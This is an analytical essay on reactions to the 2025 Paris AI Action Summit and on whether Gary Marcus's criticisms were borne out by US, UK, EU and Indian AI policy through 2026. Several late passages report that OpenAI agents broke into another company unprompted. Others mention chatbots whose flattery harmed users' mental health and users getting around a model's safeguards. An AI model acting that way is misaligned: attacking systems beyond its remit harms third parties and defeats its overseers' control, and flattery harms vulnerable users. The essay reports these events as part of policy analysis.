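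The term always suggested machines escaping human control. MacCarthy thinks this fear distracted people from dangers that were already real, such as amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and much more powerful cyberattacks.

MacCarthy doesn't oppose testing or regulation. He praises the British and American institutes for evaluating OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and thinks they were doing useful work under a misleading name. He therefore approved when Britain renamed its institute, although he didn't want it to stop looking for bias. In his view, the Paris summit set aside a speculative fear, which let the serious work continue with less confusion. He wanted the US and Britain to sign the declaration because their signatures would have helped to keep existential risk a marginal concern permanently.

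MacCarthy's position is coherent, but the declaration is poor evidence for it. The declaration covers only disinformation among the three dangers he considers real. The Bletchley signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, so the older text was better by his own list. The institutes he admires also grew out of the Bletchley process, which weakens the claim that talk of existential risk was a distraction. He presents "making innovation in AI thrive" as the summit's priority, but it is part of one of six priorities, and the same line also mentions avoiding market concentration.

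Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, gave a different reason in *The Paris AI Summit* for welcoming the move away from existential threats. They thought the declaration reflected concerns that many countries shared, including sustainability, human rights, inclusion and especially work. Vance and the declaration had both promised AI that would help workers. Citing the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, they argued that keeping this promise would require competition law, incentives for tools that make workers more productive, and unions with influence over how employers use AI. They argued that it would also require giving up AI safety as the overarching heading for regulation. They don't explain why, but they seem to think that a government focused on dangerous models may never consider who profits from safe ones.

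They were disappointed by the split between democracies, but tried to show that it was narrower than it looked. Vance's suspicion of incumbents fits the declaration's aim of avoiding market concentration, and his pro-worker language fits its passage on jobs. They were less conciliatory on free speech, arguing that a US that puts its own interests first has to let other countries do the same. They thought the leading democracies had failed in their responsibility to find a common approach, and that American pressure was already nudging the EU towards lighter rules.

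The best reply to anyone who calls Paris a retreat is that the summit moved towards the more urgent problem, if extinction is a remote possibility and job losses are a near one. But MacCarthy calls extreme risks "far-fetched" and Tasioulas and colleagues write of a "supposed existential threat" without arguing that these risks are remote or discussing the evidence in the International AI Safety Report. Adding a paragraph on catastrophic risk would also not have weakened the passages on work and energy.

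Scholars at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) disagreed about the summit in the institute's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who gave the opening keynote, found the summit energising and asked governments to be guided by "science, not science fiction". Her colleague Rob Reich thought that dismissing safety concerns to speed up development showed "a dangerous myopia".

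### The organisers' defence

The French government didn't accept that it was abandoning the work of earlier summits. Its foreign ministry said beforehand that the summit would build on Bletchley and Seoul. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* says Bletchley had started work on a scientific consensus, so the next step was to develop open technical solutions and common standards. It calls safety and security "central to trust" and says people had to trust AI before it could serve the public interest.

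The organisers also defended the wider guest list by noting that only seven countries were taking part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 were in none. This is a strong argument, because a country without an AI company is still affected by AI. It explains why France invited more countries and added more subjects, but not why it removed one of the original subjects.

The press kit also promised a chance to review the companies' voluntary safety commitments, and work on serious risks from malicious use. The programme did include a half-day crisis exercise on cyberattacks involving AI, for 250 to 300 developers and security experts. But Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, wrote that it had excluded any follow-up on the companies' commitments. They also noticed the banners in the main hall, which promoted "AI Science, not Science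 Fiction" at an event that had sidelined the scientists' report.

AI for Good, a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency, was more sympathetic, describing the summit's approach to safety as pragmatic, with an interest in "tools not rules". Reich saw a bright spot in one new example, ROOST, a project to share open online safety tools. Such software may be very useful to a website's moderators, but it can't replace testing whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

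### Mixed verdicts

Wildeford thought the summit had failed at its one job, getting governments to agree on where AI was heading and what they wanted from companies. But he found more to like than most people who share his worries. He thought French investment could give the US a "worthy competitor" other than China and keep more data centres in democracies. China, France and India had also created bodies similar to AI safety institutes, though these mostly brought existing organisations together, and the French and Indian ones had no new resources. He agreed with much of Vance's speech, but not its claim that AI would never replace human beings.

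He also warned against reading too much into the mood in Paris. The consensus on AI had been different each year from 2022 to 2025, and he expected it to be quite different again in 2026. He compared this to Covid, which people first dismissed and then predicted would change life permanently, and they were wrong both times. His forecast is sensible but vague, since he didn't say how to measure the consensus or how far it would move.

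RUSI, a British defence institute, published two commentaries that described Paris as a setback but disagreed about what to do next. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who admitted that he had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing, advised against trying to steer the next summit back to Bletchley's goals. He argued that covering extreme risks, economic growth and social harms in one meeting would set their supporters against each other and weaken the results. He preferred separate channels for security experts, focused narrowly on the most advanced models, partly because Washington might find that easier to accept. Campos and Touzet would first try splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for its public benefits. If that failed, they wanted a new forum, and were encouraged by the 1955 Geneva conference on civilian nuclear technology, which got governments talking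 during the Cold War.

They also disagreed about why Britain refused to sign. Campos and Touzet thought the refusal could mean that Britain was willing to defend the Bletchley legacy, perhaps alongside the EU. In a social media post that Mowshowitz reproduced, Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed it to a policy of never annoying the Americans. The British government has published nothing that settles which explanation is right.

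### Marcus among the critics

| Who | Did Paris drop the safety agenda? | Was that bad? | Should governments have signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Hashim) | Yes | Yes | Doesn't say |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Gave risks too little attention | Yes | Doesn't say |
| Kak and Myers West | Doesn't say; main worry is industry power | Doesn't say | Doesn't say |
| MacCarthy | Yes, existential risk | No | Yes |
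| Tasioulas and colleagues | Yes, existential risk | No | Yes, by implication |
| French government | No, safety is part of trust | Does not arise | Yes |
| Wildeford | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marcus | Makes no comparison, but says the draft does little about risks | Yes, a "wasted opportunity" | No |

Like Marcus, Mowshowitz and Wildeford opposed signing the text because it did too little about the risks. On corporate influence, Marcus is closer to Kak and Myers West, who also think governments defer to a few powerful companies. They blame the idea of a race, while he pointed to regulatory capture.

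Marcus and MacCarthy both worry about disinformation and cyberattacks, but MacCarthy wanted to push existential risk aside, whereas Marcus had asked governments before Bletchley to consider present and future risks together. Marcus also did not share the timetable for AI progress that made Hashim and Amodei so impatient. He thinks companies oversell their language models, and his objection to the declaration would be just as strong if human-level AI were decades away.

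## Have events since the summit borne Marcus out?

Marcus's verdict on the Paris summit was mostly an opinion, which later events can't simply confirm or refute. But he also made forecasts around that time, and some are specific enough to check. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, which he published around New Year, he listed these under "high confidence":

- The US would still have very little regulation to protect consumers from generative AI.
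- AI safety institutes would offer guidance but have little legal authority to stop a truly dangerous model.
- Much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance on regulation.

Marcus was describing the world at the end of 2025. He also predicted, after Vance spoke in Paris that February, that the administration would do everything in its power to protect businesses and nothing to protect individuals, but he set no date for that prediction.

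### Consumers and the law

Marcus was right that American consumers would get little protection in 2025, though this was easy to predict because it only required things to stay roughly as they were. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on safety testing on his first day back in office, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. He then turned to the states, some of which had passed AI laws of their own. *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025) reports that the order he signed on 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened states that had "onerous" laws with the loss of some federal funding. Rubin, Gass and colleagues expected the order to meet legal hurdles. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so consumers kept whatever protection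 their own states gave them.

The one clear exception was the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Marcus himself had used such images as an example. The law puts duties on the people who post the images and the sites that host them, but none on the companies whose software makes them. "Very little regulation" is therefore still a fair description, but "nothing to protect individuals" is false if taken literally.

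The White House went a little further in March 2026 with a four-page framework for federal legislation. In *Quick React*, a comment for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) thought it still put "Big Tech bottom lines over everyday people", although the passages on scams and children's data encouraged him. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) pointed out that five of the framework's seven parts ask Congress for new federal action, including on child safety and AI-enabled fraud. But the same package would override state laws, so whether consumers would gain overall depends on what Congress writes.

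### The safety institutes

The American institute was in trouble within days of the summit. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, described reports that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the institute. The firings would target employees on probation, who made up most of the institute's staff because it was new. Axios added that the administration had not invited anyone from the institute to Paris, and that it was unclear whether officials objected to the institute's work or had just picked the people who were easiest to fire.

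In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", which was odd, because companies had followed the institute's standards voluntarily. The British government kept its institute but changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, and according to Meyer it said the institute would stop focusing on bias and AI-fuelled disinformation. Marcus had counted both among the serious risks. He had also included cybercrime, which does fit the British institute's new name.

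Neither government closed its institute. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the American centre had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, as well as older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But critics doubted that the government still had the people to do this well. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) blamed the 2025 staff cuts, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly criticised the "gutting of agencies".

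Marcus was also right that the institutes lacked legal authority, though governments had set them up without it. The cuts and the new names support him more, because they show two governments shifting their focus away from the harms he cared about, just after a summit he said had achieved little.

### Did the world look to Europe?

This forecast has done worst. The EU's AI Act was the obvious model for other countries, but by the summer of 2026 the EU itself was postponing part of it. Tanner and colleagues report a 16-month delay to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act's transparency rules did take effect on 2 August, but a government looking to Europe for guidance would have seen Europeans hesitating over their own rules. In fairness to Marcus, the EU settled on this delay after the period his forecast covered.

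Other governments also had more alternatives to the EU's approach. At a Washington summit in June 2026, 34 countries joined the US in a statement that favoured a pro-growth approach to AI. The EU and Germany joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership that organised the meeting. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project. Many countries could sign all of these and still borrow from the AI Act, but it is hard to see a growing European lead in this record. Platformer noted that when American officials began to consider reviewing new models themselves, people in the industry and the administration thought the process might resemble one being developed in Britain, which is outside the EU.

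### After Paris, New Delhi

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. A month earlier, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) said that the original idea of a "safety" summit had become diluted over time. After the summit, *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" towards spreading AI's benefits.

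*Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations backed a declaration committing them to inclusive AI development, well above the 60 or so that signed in Paris. Nolan doesn't name the signatories or describe any passage on risk, so it is unclear from the article whether the US and the UK signed this time, or whether the declaration restored any of the warnings from Bletchley. Forster (2026) reported for AFP that, while leaders were still weighing their message, the US delegation warned against centralised control of generative AI. That was close to what Vance had said in Paris.

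The summit also produced voluntary commitments for frontier AI companies and announcements of more than $200 billion in investment. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* complained that the organisers had promised welfare for all and delivered mainly the investment. Bengio was due to speak about the new International AI Safety Report at the Canadian embassy, but police had closed the roads for visiting dignitaries and he had to appear by video link. The closures were not intended to sideline the report, but for the second year running, a discussion of it took place away from the main stage.

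The next summit, in New Delhi, gives Marcus's critique some support because it again produced a broad declaration, a great deal of investment and only voluntary promises from companies.

The other meetings of 2026 support him less. In June, France brought AI executives together with G7 leaders, which Tanner and colleagues saw as a continuation of French strategy since the Paris summit. That fits his worry about corporate influence. But the same G7 meeting adopted commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which address the sort of everyday harm he complained that governments ignored.

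In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states and included safety in one of its four themes. A UN scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio reported there that reliable methods of control were lagging behind what AI agents could do, and documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harms. So at least two things that the Paris signatories endorsed have happened, though the summit deserves little credit for the dialogue, which UN members had already agreed on in 2024.

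### Washington changes its mind

Wildeford had expected the consensus on AI to look quite different by 2026. In Washington it did, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the government saw it as a national security risk. According to Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials who had mocked the idea of reviewing models before release began planning to do so.

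The first attempt failed. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in Lawfare that the White House invited the heads of the big AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order in May, then called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due, when some executives were already in the air. They thought the order was extremely deferential to the industry but still "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". This is better evidence of private influence than anything Marcus offered about Paris. But it doesn't show that the industry was united against the order, because Ars Technica reported that several chief executives who couldn't attend had signalled their support.

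Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. Under it, companies may voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considered the most important clause to be the one stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". In its view, that clause ruled out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which had been Marcus's main proposal.

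Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites these events as proof that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary licensing regime. The title of an October 2026 Lawfare article similarly refers to the "New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". If these accounts are right, the US now has something close to the power that Marcus wanted, but without the published criteria or the independent agency. The safety institute's successor still can't order a company to do anything, but the Commerce Department, which runs it, can do so under export law.

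Trump's statements have gone back and forth. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and Amodei, Altman and Musk had asked for more government oversight, he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Two weeks later he and a group of company leaders signed an accord on internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as regulation didn't leave the US in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against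 robust regulations*, November 2026). The most consistent theme is China, which Vance also treated as the rival in Paris.

### Whom do the new measures protect?

The June order is mostly about national security. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), agencies will use a classified process to measure how capable models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Tanner and colleagues note that NIST has only a consultative role. The order would not cover a chatbot with weak cyber capabilities, no matter how much it harmed its users.

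This benefits individuals to some extent, because people lose money when criminals break into a bank and patients suffer when someone disables a hospital's computers. But the order doesn't deal with defamation, biased decisions or chatbots that encourage self-harm, and it doesn't make companies pay for any damage.

Marcus made much the same criticism in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, published on 13 June 2026. He called the White House order "genuinely a step in the right direction" and its encouragement of testing before release "fantastic", but complained that the testing was voluntary and focused too narrowly on cybersecurity. He contrasted the order with action by Florida, a Republican state, which had brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI over harms that the order barely touches. New York and several other states had also subpoenaed the company for information on subjects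 such as minors, health data and flattering chatbots. Marcus thought the states had no choice but to "pick up the slack", although a lawsuit comes only after someone has suffered harm.

He was much harsher about the export-control order. By his account, officials panicked when Amazon showed them that users could get around Fable's safeguards, which he said was true of essentially every language model. He wanted oversight that was bipartisan, technically well informed and calm. This is consistent with his earlier views, since an agency with published rules would be less able to act out of panic. But he overstated the damage when he wrote that the government had effectively shut down "an entire thriving industry". The order had forced one company to withdraw two models, for less than three weeks as it turned out.

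The reason for Washington's turn is more awkward for Marcus. He had warned about cybercrime for years, and in January 2025 he thought a large cyberattack involving generative AI might well happen that year, but he listed it under "low confidence". He also expected AI agents to remain unreliable. In the June post he was still accusing Anthropic of "overselling doom and their own wares". The following month hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company without being told to, as Brangham and Norris recount in the introduction to an interview with him, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. The attack fits his warnings about safety, since unreliable agents can do a lot of damage, but it fits less well with his charge that Anthropic had oversold the danger.

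Marcus's view of voluntary promises hasn't changed. On the day that Trump and the company leaders signed their accord, he gave another television interview, titled *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (PBS News, 2026).

Contrary to the other half of his February 2025 prediction, the administration has not done everything in its power to protect businesses. It took Anthropic's best products off the market, and the Pentagon tried to label the company's models a security risk. In September the administration turned down a request for more oversight from the heads of leading AI companies, which is hard to explain if those companies control policy. It has been more willing to restrain companies for national security reasons than to hold them accountable for harm to their users.
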